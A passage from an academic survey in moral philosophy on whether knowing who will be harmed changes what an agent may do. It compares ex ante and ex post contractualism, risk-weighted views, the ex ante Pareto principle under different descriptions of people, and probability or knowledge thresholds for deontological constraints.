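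Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view for another reason. A rule that chose a tiny minority at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments could improve everybody's prospects beforehand, but most people think it would be monstrous. Frick replies that when a rule works through several voluntary actions, each action must be justifiable to everyone when it is performed. The rule fails once the experimenters face a particular unwilling subject. The ex ante view can therefore reject the experiments, because its verdict can change once the subject is identified. An agent that can predict who will be chosen knows the subject from the beginning, so for that agent the rule fails at its first step.

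### The trapped miner

In Frick's case of Jones, the trapped miner, nobody would hesitate to save Jones if the safety work protected only one person, Bob. Each of the 100 future miners has the same claim as Bob, so the other 99 make no difference to an ex ante contractualist, who compares people's claims one at a time.

Frick thinks that ex post contractualists have to abandon Jones, because the safety work is expected to save two people with complaints as strong as his. Rüger disagrees, because the work has only about a 27 per cent chance of saving exactly two people and about a 60 per cent chance of saving at least two. He thinks an ex post contractualist should take those chances into account and may well rescue Jones. He also thinks the future miners' risks differ from a hundred people's headaches, because one person suffers the whole of any death the risks produce, while nobody suffers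 the sum of the headaches.

A perfect predictor would have a simpler problem. About 13 per cent of the time, it would find that the safety work would save nobody, and it would rescue Jones. About 27 per cent of the time, it would find one person with a claim equal to Jones's, and the rest of the time it would find two or more. A human can't know which of these situations an informed agent would face, so the full-information principle gives no guidance in the case.

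With 1,000 future miners, the safety work would save 20 people on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than two is less than 1 in 10 million. Frick concedes that rescuing Jones here "goes too far". He keeps ex ante contractualism as one part of morality and adds a separate principle about people's well-being, which can outweigh Jones's claim when enough lives are at stake. Rüger objects that this is ad hoc, and that ex post contractualists could add the same principle to excuse their own awkward verdicts. The principle wouldn't help Frick with the opaque boxes either, since total welfare there is also higher if the one hostage is left to die (twenty-five losses of 0.5 come to 12.5, which is more than 10).

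### Suitcases on a footbridge

In all these cases the agent is mostly choosing whom to save. In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare (2016) applies the one-person-at-a-time reasoning to constraints, where the agent does the harm. He argues that an agent should do what is best in expectation for everybody, even when a constraint would forbid it, because it is fine to act in one person's expected interests and many such acts can add up to an interaction with a group.

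Kowalczyk's *People in Suitcases* (2022) gives a small version of Hare's case. Someone has shut A, B and C in separate suitcases and shuffled the suitcases. A runaway trolley is heading for two of them, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. An agent can pull a lever that drops the third suitcase in front of the trolley, which kills the person inside and saves the other two. As far as anyone knows, each person has a 1 in 3 chance of death if the agent pulls the lever and a 2 in 3 chance otherwise.

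To break this into single-person choices, Kowalczyk adapts another of Hare's cases and imagines a second track with its own trolley, footbridge and three suitcases full of sand. A button moves A from a suitcase at the first track to the matching suitcase at the second, and two more buttons do the same for B and C. If the agent presses any button, the suitcase on the second footbridge falls and stops the second trolley. Pressing A's button cuts A's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects nobody else, so it seems clear that the agent should press it, and the same goes for B's and C's buttons. But pressing all three has the same result as pulling the lever.

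Kowalczyk points out a gap in this reasoning. If pressing A's button means that the agent will go on to press the other two, then the first press is a choice about all three people, and a defender of the constraint can refuse it. He fills the gap by comparing the options in pairs. Moving A is better than moving nobody, moving A and B is better than moving A alone, and moving all three is better than moving two. But the defender of the constraint holds that moving nobody is better than moving all three, so these rankings are circular. Kowalczyk constructs a sequence of choices in which an agent with these rankings lets two people die and traumatises the third, when it could have avoided the trauma without giving anything up.

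Now suppose everyone knows that A is on the footbridge. Pulling the lever is no longer in A's interest, so the view Kowalczyk calls ex-ante deontology forbids it. On that view, a constraint gives way only when the act gives everybody a better prospect. Its supporters therefore think the agent must pull the lever when nobody knows who is on the footbridge, and must not when the name is known. According to Kowalczyk, Hare thinks an agent who knows may still pull the lever but no longer has to. The philosopher Kieran Setiya holds that an agent who doesn't know may pull the lever or not, and that an agent who knows must not. The verdict stays the same only on the two extreme positions, which are that there are no constraints and the agent should always pull the lever, or that ignorance doesn't lift the constraint and the agent should never pull it.

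Hare's explanation is that the more an agent knows about the details of people's lives, the harder it is to weigh those lives against each other. This also lets him answer the better-informed adviser, because advice from someone for whom the options have become incommensurable needn't bind someone who can still compare them. Setiya objects that the case would be no different if A, B and C were perfect duplicates of one another, or strangers about whom the agent knew nothing. If Hare is right, presumably a predictor that knew only A's record number would still have to pull the lever, and one that knew A's life story wouldn't.

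A view whose verdicts depend on what people know can run into trouble when they learn more partway through an act. In one of Kowalczyk's cases, the lever is rusty, so the agent must start pushing it at 12:00. At 13:00 everyone finds out who is in which suitcase, and the trolley arrives at 13:15. An ex-ante deontologist starts pushing because doing so is in everybody's interest at the time, and stops an hour later because it no longer is. The two people on the track die, just as they would have if the agent had never touched the lever, and the person on the footbridge is mildly traumatised without anyone benefiting.

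Judith Thomson once proposed that the agent may carry out the plan because there was a time when it was to everyone's advantage. On this view, whether the agent may act depends on what the agent used to know. Suppose two agents both know today that A is on the footbridge. One predicted long ago that such an accident would happen but learned only today that A would be the person there. The other always knew it would be A. On Thomson's proposal, the first agent may drop the suitcase and the second may not, which Kowalczyk finds hard to believe. The proposal would also mean that a perfect predictor never qualifies for the exception, because it was never ignorant of who the victim would be.

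### Counting the risk as well as the harm

Suikkanen tries to keep the ex post view while permitting Vaccine 2. He notices that people can object to having a risk imposed on them even when nothing comes of it. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith still has a complaint. If it does fire, Smith can complain about both the shooting and the risk. Suikkanen therefore lets each person add the two complaints together, and he calls this view risk-acknowledging ex post contractualism.

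Under Vaccine 1, a child called Ben can object to his paralysed leg and to having been certain to suffer it. Under Vaccine 2, a child called Stephen can object to his death and to having faced a 1 in 1,000 risk of it. If complaints about risk count for enough, Ben's combined complaint is stronger than Stephen's, and the agent should choose Vaccine 2.

Suppose a complaint about risk is the expected harm multiplied by some weight w. On Rüger's scale, Ben's total is then 2 + 2w and Stephen's is 10 + 0.01w, so Ben's is larger when w is above about 4. Ben's paralysis would have to count once as a harm and about four more times as a risk. That is a lot, because for Ben the risk and the harm are hardly separate burdens. Suikkanen would reply that his principles cover many situations, and that people live their whole lives under the risks those principles impose. He also allows the weight to vary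 and says that some version of his view will match any verdicts people find plausible. That protects the view from counterexamples, but it also means that its agreement with our intuitions is weak evidence for it.

Learning the victim's name can still change the verdict. If the agent knows that Vaccine 2 will fail for Stephen, his total rises to 10 + 10w, which is greater than Ben's whatever the weight. But Suikkanen understands a risk as a frequency, meaning how often a harm befalls people in some group, so Stephen's risk depends on which group he is counted in. If the group is all children, his risk is 1 in 1,000. If something in his blood already determines that the vaccine will fail, and his group is the children with such blood, his risk is 1 whether or not anyone has tested him. In that case, learning his name would make no difference, but Vaccine 2 would have been wrong even before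 the agent learned it.

Suikkanen treats the trapped miner in a similar way. People assure each other of help in an emergency, so Jones can object both to dying and to being left to die. That extra complaint breaks the tie in his favour when the safety work would save only a couple of lives. When the work would save 20,000, each victim's complaint about living under such a dangerous rule outweighs Jones's extra complaint. But if a predictor knew which two miners the safety work would save, they too could object that someone knew they needed help and left them to die, so Jones's extra complaint would no longer break the tie.

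### Three kinds of strength

Francis thinks both standard views are wrong. Against the ex ante view, he imagines a random draw that will pick 800 out of eight million New Yorkers to die. An agent can save those 800 or save Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, so the ex ante view favours Ted. In a more extreme version, the ex ante view would favour saving Ted's left hand over a trillion lives, if the draw covered a large enough population. Francis makes the draw truly indeterministic, so these chances are objective, and Steuwer, who thinks objective chances are what matter, is prepared to defend saving Ted.

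Francis argues against the ex post view using a lottery with 100 million tickets. Ninety-nine million people are each forced to hold one ticket, and the person whose number comes up will die. An agent can either stop the lottery or spare 99 million other people a broken finger. Francis first supposes that only one person, Bill, holds a ticket. Nearly everyone would spare the fingers, since Bill's risk is 1 in 100 million and people drive each other to hospital with a broken finger even though this puts pedestrians at similar risk. Francis then adds the other ticket holders one at a time. Adding people with claims like Bill's can't make his claim, or any of theirs, stronger. Once all 99 million people hold tickets, there is a 99 per cent chance that someone will die, but each person's risk is still only 1 in 100 million.

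Michael Otsuka defends the ex post side by arguing that whoever dies will be a flesh-and-blood person, who has a strong claim now even though nobody can say who it is. Francis asks whether Bill would have such a claim if he held the only ticket and his number was going to come up. If he would, then the strength of his claim depends on the result of the draw, and the theory gives no useful guidance to an agent who can't know the result. If he wouldn't, then Bill's claim gets stronger when other people join the lottery, which Francis thinks a contractualist can't accept. A perfect predictor would avoid the first problem if the draw were already settled, because it would know whether Bill's number was coming up and could follow Otsuka's theory.

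Francis's own proposal starts from the idea that a death can outweigh any number of headaches, though a large number of lost limbs can outweigh a death. He separates three things that people usually run together when they call a claim strong:

- how much the claim adds to the total on its side, which depends on the expected harm
- how well it can silence much smaller claims on the other side, which also depends on the expected harm
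- how well it resists being silenced, which depends on how bad the harm would be if it happened

A small risk of death therefore always counts, even against a certain death, but it can't make a broken finger irrelevant. The 800 expected deaths among the New Yorkers outweigh the harm to Ted, and the broken fingers in the lottery outweigh the small risk of death.

Francis accepts that his view sometimes favours preventing trivial harms over preventing a statistical death. He defends this with the example of in-flight entertainment systems. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, according to one estimate, and these systems account for between 0.003 and 0.01 per cent of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making them kills between 100 and 330 people a year, yet it is far from obvious that manufacturers should stop. If the factories instead leaked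 a chemical that was certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy each year, the case for stopping would look much stronger. Francis admits that his figures are rough, but his argument needs only one death a year.

If a predictor could trace the pollution to its victims, the actual case would become the allergy case. Francis offers a rule for assigning claims only for cases where the agent and everyone affected have the same information. He leaves open what to do when they don't, as when a predictor knows who will die and the victims do not.

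### Learning the names without learning anything else

The views differ a good deal in how often their verdicts change just because we know who the victims are. The table gives their verdicts in three cases, first without that knowledge and then with it. It uses a weight on risk of 5 for Suikkanen's view. For Francis's view, it treats disfigurement as too minor to count next to a certain death, but not paralysis of a leg.

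| | Unexploded Mine | Glass Box | Vaccine 1 or Vaccine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Clear the mine in both | Let the hostage die in both | Vaccine 2 in both |
| Ex post contractualism | Clear the mine in both | Save the hostage in both | Vaccine 1 in both |
| Ex ante contractualism | Stay in bed, then clear the mine | Let the hostage die, then save the hostage | Vaccine 2, then Vaccine 1 |
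| Suikkanen's synthesis | Clear the mine in both | Save the hostage in both | Vaccine 2, then Vaccine 1 |
| Francis's view | Clear the mine in both | Let the hostage die, then save the hostage | Vaccine 2 in both |

The ex ante contractualist's verdict changes in every case, while the two middle positions each change in only one. The synthesis changes in the vaccine case because its complaint about risk depends on the odds each child faces. Francis's view changes in the hostage case because disfigurement counts when weighed against a 1 in 26 risk of death but not against certain death.

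Learning who the victim will be never changes the verdict of a utilitarian or an ex post contractualist. But a forecast can also reveal how many victims there will be, and that can change the verdict under either view.

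## What it takes to know who will be harmed

Anyone whose verdict depends on whether the agent knows who the victim is must explain what knowing this requires, because an agent who knows that someone will die always knows the victim under some description. Even without a forecast, the owner whose solvent will kill ten residents knows that the first resident to die of it will die of it. If "the first resident to die" is enough to identify a person, the owner already knows of a particular person who will die, and Frick's contrast between the two kinds of knowledge disappears. Daniels's minimal condition does not rule out identifying a person this way.

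Logicians who study knowledge have the same problem. The step from "the agent knows that the first resident to die will die" to "there is someone who the agent knows will die" looks valid, but the premise is trivial and the conclusion is something the agent would have to find out. The usual remedy is to add a premise, that the agent knows who the first resident to die is. This blocks the step, but the result then depends on what "knows who" means, and people use that phrase loosely. A nurse who knows a patient only as the man in bed nine knows who he is for the purpose of bringing him lunch, but not for the purpose of telephoning his wife.

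### Two patients and one dose

The problem also affects how we calculate ex ante complaints. In *The ex ante pareto principle*, Anna Mahtani (2017) argued that a person's prospects can depend on which designator (a name or description) we use to pick them out. In *Names that contain multitudes* (2024), she imagines sharing some marking with a colleague, Dr Brown, while playing online chess against someone called Nerdslayer, not knowing that they are the same man. She expects Dr Brown to benefit if she stops playing and finishes the marking, and Nerdslayer to benefit if she plays on.

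The main example in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* is a doctor, Penelope, who has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. The receptionist tells her that Ms Smith has arrived and that Ms Jones will come later. Penelope knows these are Alice and Belinda but not which is which, and thinks both possibilities equally likely. She can give the whole dose to the first patient to arrive, which is worth 10 to that patient and leaves the other with 0, or split it, which is worth 4 to each.

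| Patient described as | First come, first served, if Ms Smith is Alice | First come, first served, if Ms Smith is Belinda | First come, first served, expected | Split, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Belinda | 0 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Ms Smith | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Ms Jones | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Alice and Belinda both do better under "first come, first served", so the ex ante Pareto principle implies that Penelope should choose it. Ms Smith and Ms Jones are the same two people, but when they are described by those names, Ms Jones does worse under "first come, first served", so the principle doesn't settle what Penelope should do. The expected total is 10 under either description, and only its distribution changes.

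The conflict would remain even if the figures for Ms Smith and Ms Jones were not just the final outcomes. For example, if the medicine had a small chance of failing, Ms Smith's figure would fall slightly below 10 and would clearly be a prospect.

The problem can also arise without a mix-up at reception. Suppose the agent has tossed a fair coin but doesn't know how it landed. Define "the F" as Chris if the coin landed heads and Dom if it landed tails, and "the F*" as the other person. A policy that gives 10 to Chris on heads and 10 to Dom on tails gives each of them an expected 5, but it gives the F a certain 10 and the F* nothing. Whenever the agent is uncertain about anything, new descriptions can be defined in this way. They make no difference if the policy affects only one person, if everyone fares equally well in every outcome, or if the agent has no uncertainty left.

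### Which descriptions count

Mahtani argues that "Chris" can't be privileged over "the F" merely because it is a name, since the agent can decide to call whoever is the F "Frank". Requiring plenty of information about the person doesn't work either. She borrows from the philosopher Gareth Evans the idea of a mental dossier on each person we think about. Somebody who has looked under the sofa could show the agent photographs of the F and tell stories about him until the dossier labelled "the F" was much fuller than the one labelled "Chris". If only well-filled dossiers counted, the principle would not protect people about whom the agent knew little, although it was supposed to cover everyone. She adds that a rule favouring the fullest dossiers would be arbitrary and open to manipulation, because learning a trivial fact about someone could change what the agent should do.

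She therefore allows every set of designators that the agent knows to pick out each person exactly once, and considers two ways to repair the principle. An option could be required to be better for everyone under at least one such set, or under all of them.

The permissive repair turns the principle into utilitarianism. Suppose a policy gives six people welfare levels of 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and someone has rolled an unrelated die where the agent can't see it. The agent can define six descriptions, each of which picks out a different one of the six people for each possible roll. The person picked out by each description then has an expected welfare of 12/6 = 2. The same method works for any policy, so whichever policy has the larger total welfare is better for everybody under some set of descriptions.

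This result is a serious problem for anyone who believes in constraints. We can use the die to define six descriptions for the surgeon's healthy patient and the five people who need organs. Under each description, the person described has a 1 in 6 chance of dying if the surgeon operates and a 5 in 6 chance if not. Killing the patient is then in everyone's interest, even though the surgeon knows the patient's name.

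*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* prefers the strict repair because the ex ante Pareto principle was appealing for its concern for each person considered separately, and the permissive repair is sensitive only to the total. The strict repair leaves a weaker principle that applies to fewer choices, but people who start from concern for each person can still accept it.

Under the strict repair, pulling the lever is also no longer in everyone's interest in the case of the three people in suitcases. It improves the odds for A, B and C when they are identified by name, but it is certain to kill "the person on the footbridge". So the argument that ignorance lifts the constraint fails.

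### A fair lottery and Ms Unlucky

Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, accepts that something has gone wrong when uncertainty about names alone makes an unequal policy better for everyone. But he thinks it is too strict to require that a policy be better for everyone under every set of designators. Suppose that half a dose is almost useless, so that splitting a dose gives Alice and Belinda a tiny benefit ε each, while tossing a coin for the whole dose gives each an expected benefit of 0.5. Both women would want the coin toss. Now call whoever will get the dose Ms Lucky and the other woman Ms Unlucky. Ms Unlucky gets 0 from the coin toss and ε from the split, so the coin toss is no longer better for everyone under every set of designators. Bovens thinks a fair lottery that both women would want shouldn't lose this support because we add a pair of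 names.

The objection is strong against the principle but weaker against anyone who uses it. The strict repair removes one argument for the coin but still permits it, and Penelope could choose the coin because its expected total is 1, compared with 2ε for the split. Bovens's real complaint is that the total is the wrong reason, since the coin seems right because both women would choose it for themselves. Mass Vaccination has the same structure on a larger scale. Vaccine 2 is better than Vaccine 1 for each child identified by name, but worse for "the youngest child for whom it will fail". Frick's assurance that the agent did what was in each child's best interest holds only if that description doesn't count.

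Other philosophers think the puzzle has a better solution, which resembles the logicians' standard one and leaves the ex ante Pareto principle unchanged. They add that even if the puzzle stayed unsolved, the damage to ethics and welfare economics would be limited. Frick needs a solution of this kind, because he has to explain why a child's name counts and "the youngest child for whom it will fail" doesn't.

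The stakes become clear if we apply the same reasoning to complaints. Let L(i, s) be what person i loses if things turn out as s, and let q(s) be the probability of s. A named person's ex ante complaint is the average of L(i, s) over all the outcomes. A description such as "the first to die" can pick out different people in different outcomes. No description can have a larger average loss than

Σ q(s) × (the largest loss that anyone suffers in s)

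and "whoever loses most" has exactly that. If every description can raise a complaint, the strongest complaint against the solvent is therefore 10 before any forecast, because someone is certain to die. In the factory with independent risks, where somebody dies 86.5 per cent of the time, it is 8.65, as it is on average for a perfect predictor who uses only names.

Whether prediction turns statistical victims into identified ones depends on which descriptions of people count. If all descriptions count, the human owner already faced full-sized complaints before any prediction, and ex ante contractualism agrees with the version of ex post contractualism that takes account of probability. If only some count, someone must say which ones and why, and Mahtani objects that choosing them is itself a moral decision.

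### A record number, a genotype or a location

Suppose the factory's forecaster identifies exactly which ten residents will die, but only by medical record number. If the owner has a register that matches numbers to names, this is hardly different from having their names. If the register is missing, the owner knows that patient 2487341 will die but still gives Alice a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. The strongest complaint is then 10 if we go by record numbers and 0.0001 if we go by names. An ex ante contractualist would therefore close the factory on the first description and keep it open on the second, even though the owner's knowledge is the same.

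Rüger's doctors, who have test results that are not matched to names, are in this position. They already know, by sample number, which children the vaccine will fail. If knowing the sample numbers counts as knowing who will be harmed, recovering the names changes nothing and there is no reason to switch vaccines, so Rüger's objection to a second lottery no longer applies.

There seems to be no good reason to rank the name above the record number. Both labels were assigned before the forecast, and either leads to one person if the agent has the right directory. Someone organising a vaccination programme from a database might know patients only by their numbers, so the name "Alice" would not help them find her.

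Knowing a victim's genotype is enough to identify them only if the agent can use it to tell them apart from other people. In Otsuka's Dust, the government knows from the beginning that the cloud will kill the Californian with the predisposition. That description adds no information, because having the predisposition just means being the person whom the dust would kill. But if a hospital has already sequenced everyone's genome and a forecaster reports the variant responsible, the agent can use the variant to find the victim's address.

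Similar considerations apply to a location. "Whoever is living at 14 Mill Lane" identifies someone as well as a name does. "Whoever is crossing at the junction at 9:14 tomorrow" is specific enough for closing the junction, though it leaves open whether anything has yet determined who that will be.

These cases suggest that a description identifies someone if the agent could use it before acting to find them, or at least to warn or exempt them. "The first resident to die" fails this test, and a record number passes it if there is a register. The test explains why identification often matters in practice, since an owner who can find the ten may be able to move them out of the area. But it doesn't explain why identification would matter in Vaccine 3, where the agent has the list of doomed children and still can't help them without paralysing everyone else. The list might matter morally there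 because it lets the agent address the children and hear their objections, but Steuwer thinks that a justification is no better for being addressed to someone by name.

Mahtani advises policymakers to ask how else they could have designated the people affected, and whether that would change the decision. It would change the decision for the owner with the record numbers, and the ex ante view gives no basis for choosing which answer to act on.

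### How sure the agent has to be

Real forecasts contain errors. Suppose the owner still expects ten deaths, and a forecast names ten residents with 95 per cent confidence in each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten names are right is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. On average 9.5 names are right, and the chance that none is right is about 1 in 10 trillion. The remaining 0.5 expected deaths are spread over everyone else.

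An ex ante contractualist has no difficulty with this forecast, since the strongest complaint is 9.5 and the factory closes, but a constraint that takes effect at some degree of certainty does face a problem. Jackson and Smith (2006) give the best-known version of the problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, where they ask how a theory with an absolute prohibition should treat an act that may or may not break it. The natural reply is that the act is forbidden if the probability that it breaks the prohibition exceeds some threshold t.

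They object to this with a case of two skiers, which *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney 2018) sets out in detail. Each skier is about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and an agent can stop each only by shooting him. The agent's moral theory requires killing a deliberate attacker to protect others and absolutely forbids killing someone who is a threat by accident. Suppose the limit t on the probability of killing an innocent person is 10 per cent, and each skier independently has a 9 per cent chance of being innocent. Each shot is under the limit, so the agent ought to take both. But the chance that the two shots kill at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.91² ≈ 17 per cent, which is over the limit, so the agent ought not to take both.

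Diffuse risks have the same structure, with a million people instead of two. Each resident's risk from the solvent is far below any sensible limit, but the solvent is certain to kill someone. A limit on the chance that the whole act kills anyone would require closing the factory, with or without a forecast of who will die, and would prohibit most of what the limit was meant to allow.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the threshold view avoids the dilemma if the constraint rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to the 9 per cent chance that he is innocent, and no individual can object to the combined 17 per cent chance. This also preserves the difference between the diffuse risk and the list. Before the forecast, no resident could object to more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, but after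 it, ten of them can object to a 95 per cent chance.

But the reply needs an answer to Mahtani. Let "the suspect" be the innocent skier if exactly one of them is innocent, and the skier on the left otherwise. The suspect is a real person halfway down the mountain, and the probability that he is innocent is 17 per cent. If he may object under that description, the dilemma returns. To avoid it, Aboodi and colleagues must hold that a person may object only under ordinary descriptions, such as "the skier on the left".

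### Where to put the threshold

If the threshold is anywhere between 0 and 95 per cent, the factory must close after the forecast. At 99 per cent it may keep running, although the owner expects 9.5 of the ten people on the list to die. The choice of threshold therefore matters a good deal, and it isn't obvious why any number should be special. Tarsney asks how an act could be perfectly all right at 27 per cent and strictly forbidden at 28.

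He derives a probability threshold from a principle that is hard to reject. An option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you may have promised to help Petunia paint her house this afternoon, and you have tickets to a match. If you didn't promise, painting is worth 5 and the match 20. If you did, painting is worth more than 20 and the match less than 5. When the probability that you promised is exactly one half, painting and the match are equally likely to reach 20. But painting is certain to reach 5, while the match has only a one-half chance of doing so, and only painting can exceed 20. Painting therefore dominates. If the probability falls to 49 per cent, the match becomes slightly more likely to reach 20, and painting no longer dominates.

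This gives a threshold of one half in the simplest cases, which falls if the agent is also unsure which option is more enjoyable. Tarsney treats it as a minimum requirement, since a judge who sentences people with a 49 per cent chance of being innocent can't be behaving well. It is certainly too lax for the factory, because an owner who followed it could expose 20 named residents to a 49 per cent chance of death each, with about the same expected toll as before.

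A stricter model is the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, which Lazar, in *In dubious battle*, considers for killing and rejects.

### Knowledge instead of a number

The first premise of the numbered argument depends on what the agent *knows*, not on a probability. In *Duty and knowledge*, Isaacs (2014) explores a related rule for deontologists, who accept constraints. As Tarsney states the rule, an agent may take a morally risky option only if she knows that it isn't of a prohibited type. Lee-Stronach (2018) notes in *Morality Under Risk* that Isaacs does not end up endorsing it.

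That is much more demanding than the first premise because it resolves doubt in favor of the possible victim. The table applies both rules, and two thresholds on each person's risk, to the solvent.

| | No forecast: 1 in 100,000 each | 1 per cent for each of 1,000 carriers | 95 per cent for each of ten names | Certainty about ten names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden above 50 per cent | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
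| Forbidden above 99 per cent | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| Forbidden if the owner knows of a particular victim | Open | Open | Depends on what counts as knowledge | Closed |
| Permitted only if the owner knows that nobody will die | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |

Under the rule in the last row, forecasts of who will die make no difference, because the owner knows from the start that the solvent will kill somebody. So replacing a numerical threshold with a requirement of knowledge doesn't by itself support the claim that better predictors are more constrained. That claim needs the rule in the third row, and the 95 per cent forecast is a hard case for that rule.

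If 95 per cent is enough for knowledge, the owner knows that Alice will die, that Bob will die, and so on for all ten people on the list. Someone who knows each of ten things can normally conclude, and so know, that all ten are true. But there is a 40 per cent chance that the list contains a mistake, which is too much doubt for the owner to know that everyone on it will die. If 95 per cent isn't enough, the owner doesn't know that any particular person will die, and so is permitted to run the factory despite being practically certain that it will kill somebody on the list.

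Raising a forecast's confidence doesn't clearly turn it into knowledge. Most people would hesitate to say that the holder of one ticket in a lottery of 100 million knows that it will lose. If odds alone never amount to knowledge, statistical forecasts never give anyone knowledge of who will die, however accurate they become, and the third premise of the argument is false. Yet Fried's gunman surely knows that he is about to kill the person in front of him, although the gun might misfire. Perhaps he knows because he can see what he is doing. If so, a forecast would need to provide something similar, such as a traced mechanism from the vapour to Alice's lungs, to give the owner knowledge.

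Dutant and Littlejohn describe a case in *n-1 Guilty Men* that raises a further problem. Agnes has given each child in her care a fair hearing and found each one guilty of something. Her sister, who is almost never wrong, then texts that exactly one of them is innocent, and the network fails before she can say which. Agnes still seems to know, in each case, that the child is guilty. It appears that she shouldn't punish all of them, must punish some, and has no grounds for treating any of them differently.

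The owner would be in Agnes's position if the forecaster reported that exactly one of the ten names was wrong. The owner could then know at most the nine correct names, because nobody can know a falsehood. A constraint that depends on knowledge would forbid running the factory on account of those nine people but not the tenth, Zoe, and the owner could not tell that hers was the wrong name.

In practice this matters less for the owner than for Agnes. If Agnes acts on a mistaken verdict, she punishes an innocent child, whereas an owner who closes the factory partly for Zoe's sake does her no harm if the prediction about her was mistaken. Dutant and Littlejohn assume that bare statistics are the wrong kind of evidence for blame or punishment. That is easy to accept, but it doesn't follow that they are the wrong kind of evidence for holding back. Requiring knowledge is most attractive when the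 agent is about to do something to the person named, whereas the constraint against killing requires the agent to refrain.

Tenenbaum's *Action, Deontology, and Risk* gives the knowledge rule some support. He argues that deontologists should not treat a risky choice as a scaled-down version of a certain one, because an agent who cannot know that a certain act is in her power has different actions available. On such a view, an owner with a 95 per cent forecast is gambling with Alice's life, while an owner with a perfect one is killing her. These can be different wrongs with different rules, so a sharp change between them need not be a problem. But this leaves open how the rule against gambling treats a 95 per cent chance of death, and a good but imperfect forecaster would mostly face cases of that sort.

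### From a small risk to a list of names

Tarsney ends with a chain of cases that tests whether knowing who will die can make such a moral difference. An agent may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. If so, a thousand agents may each do this independently, with different people at risk, although it is 99.996 per cent certain that someone innocent will die. If they may, one agent may do it a thousand times over a lifetime, or all at once, or by pressing a single button, or as a single choice. If that is permissible, it remains so when the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and it should still be permissible when the agent knows their names.

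The conclusion is that the agent may kill ten named innocent people to save 10,000. This refutes an absolute prohibition but is compatible with a constraint that gives way when enough lives are at stake. The last step is still awkward, whatever the stakes, for anyone who ties a constraint to identification. Tarsney thinks that rejecting that step would allow an agent to kill a few people to save many, as long as the agent avoided learning anything that identified them. He would rather reject the earlier step that combines a thousand separate choices into one.

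A defender of the knowledge-relative view has to stop at the last step, and imperfect forecasts divide that step into many smaller ones. The agent's confidence in each name might rise from 1 per cent to 50, then to 95 and 99.9. Unless the ten become identified at one of these points, their protection has to grow by degrees. Lazar (2017) defends a graded view of this kind, on which harming someone is worse the more likely the act was to harm an innocent person. Tarsney objects that multiplying probability and seriousness together in this way removes most of what made the view a theory of constraints. The objection has some force, because under a graded rule a large enough benefit can always outweigh a 95 per cent chance of killing Alice. But a rule that applies only above a fixed probability gives her no protection just below it.

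## Victims whose identity is not yet settled

In cases like the roulette wheel, nothing has yet settled who will die. These cases are the strongest limit on the claim that a victim is statistical only in relation to what some agent knows. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, reserves "statistical" for victims of this kind and uses "unidentifiable" for a definite person whom the agent cannot pick out.

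### Dust, Wheel and Guns

In *Risking Life and Limb*, Otsuka devised a sequence of cases that Steuwer later extended. In the first, Dust, the government can stop the comet's pathogen either in a way that makes Bob Johnson lose his leg or by killing the one Californian with the genetic predisposition. Wheel is the same, except that the roulette wheel picks the Californian. In Guns, an automated weapons system will shoot down the comet, but it also has a gun pointing at each Californian. Each gun independently has a 1 in 40 million chance of firing, determined by a truly random process.

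Going by the government's evidence, every Californian runs a risk of 1 in 40 million in all three cases, and the expected toll is one death. In Dust, a particular person is certain to die. In Wheel it is certain that someone will die, but there is nobody who is certain to. In Guns the number of deaths is open too. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/40,000,000)^40,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent

and there is a 26 per cent chance of at least two and an 8 per cent chance of at least three.

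Otsuka thinks Bob should lose his leg in Wheel just as in Dust. He would discount a complaint by the chance that *someone* will suffer the harm, rather than by each individual's chance. Suppose losing a leg is a loss of 2, as paralysis was on Rüger's scale, and death is a loss of 10. The complaint on the Californian side is then 10 in Dust and Wheel and about 6.3 in Guns, so it outweighs Bob's in all three cases. Otsuka accepts that in Wheel nobody could know the victim's identity even in principle, but he thinks this hardly weakens the case for preventing the greater harm.

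### Counting only settled fates

Steuwer agrees about Dust but disagrees about Wheel and Guns. He discounts each person's complaint by their objective chance of being harmed, however likely the harm looks to the agent, and calls this view objective ex ante contractualism. In Dust, the Californian with the predisposition has an objective chance of 1, so their complaint keeps its full strength. In Wheel and Guns, everyone's objective chance is 1 in 40 million, so on his view Bob should keep his leg.

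This gives an answer to Mahtani's question about which descriptions of people should count. For Steuwer, a description counts if it picks out the same person however the act turns out. "The Californian with the genetic predisposition" counts because the past already fixes who that is, but "the Californian whom the ball will hit" does not, because that could turn out to be any Californian.

When several descriptions pass this test, Steuwer prefers those that reveal the objective risks. In his variation on one of Mahtani's cases, a doctor must give the same treatment to two patients with different diseases and doesn't know who has which. Steuwer thinks she would deceive herself if she identified the patients only by name and concluded that their interests don't conflict, because she knows that "the patient with disease x" and "the patient with disease y" have opposite interests.

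On Steuwer's view, the owner of the factory whose solvent kills ten residents because of their genes faces ten full complaints before anyone predicts who will die, and a perfect predictor in the owner's place would face the same ten. If the solvent instead killed people by a truly random process, neither the owner nor the predictor could name a victim beforehand. So on this view, naming the victims never brings an act under a constraint.

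Learning how a harm comes about can still matter to an agent's decision. Steuwer compares a vaccine that kills through a random mutation with one that kills people who have a certain gene. If a health ministry believed the first mechanism was at work and then discovered it was the second, it would have to reconsider the vaccine, even if it did not know which children carried the gene.

### Why an unsettled victim might have a weaker complaint

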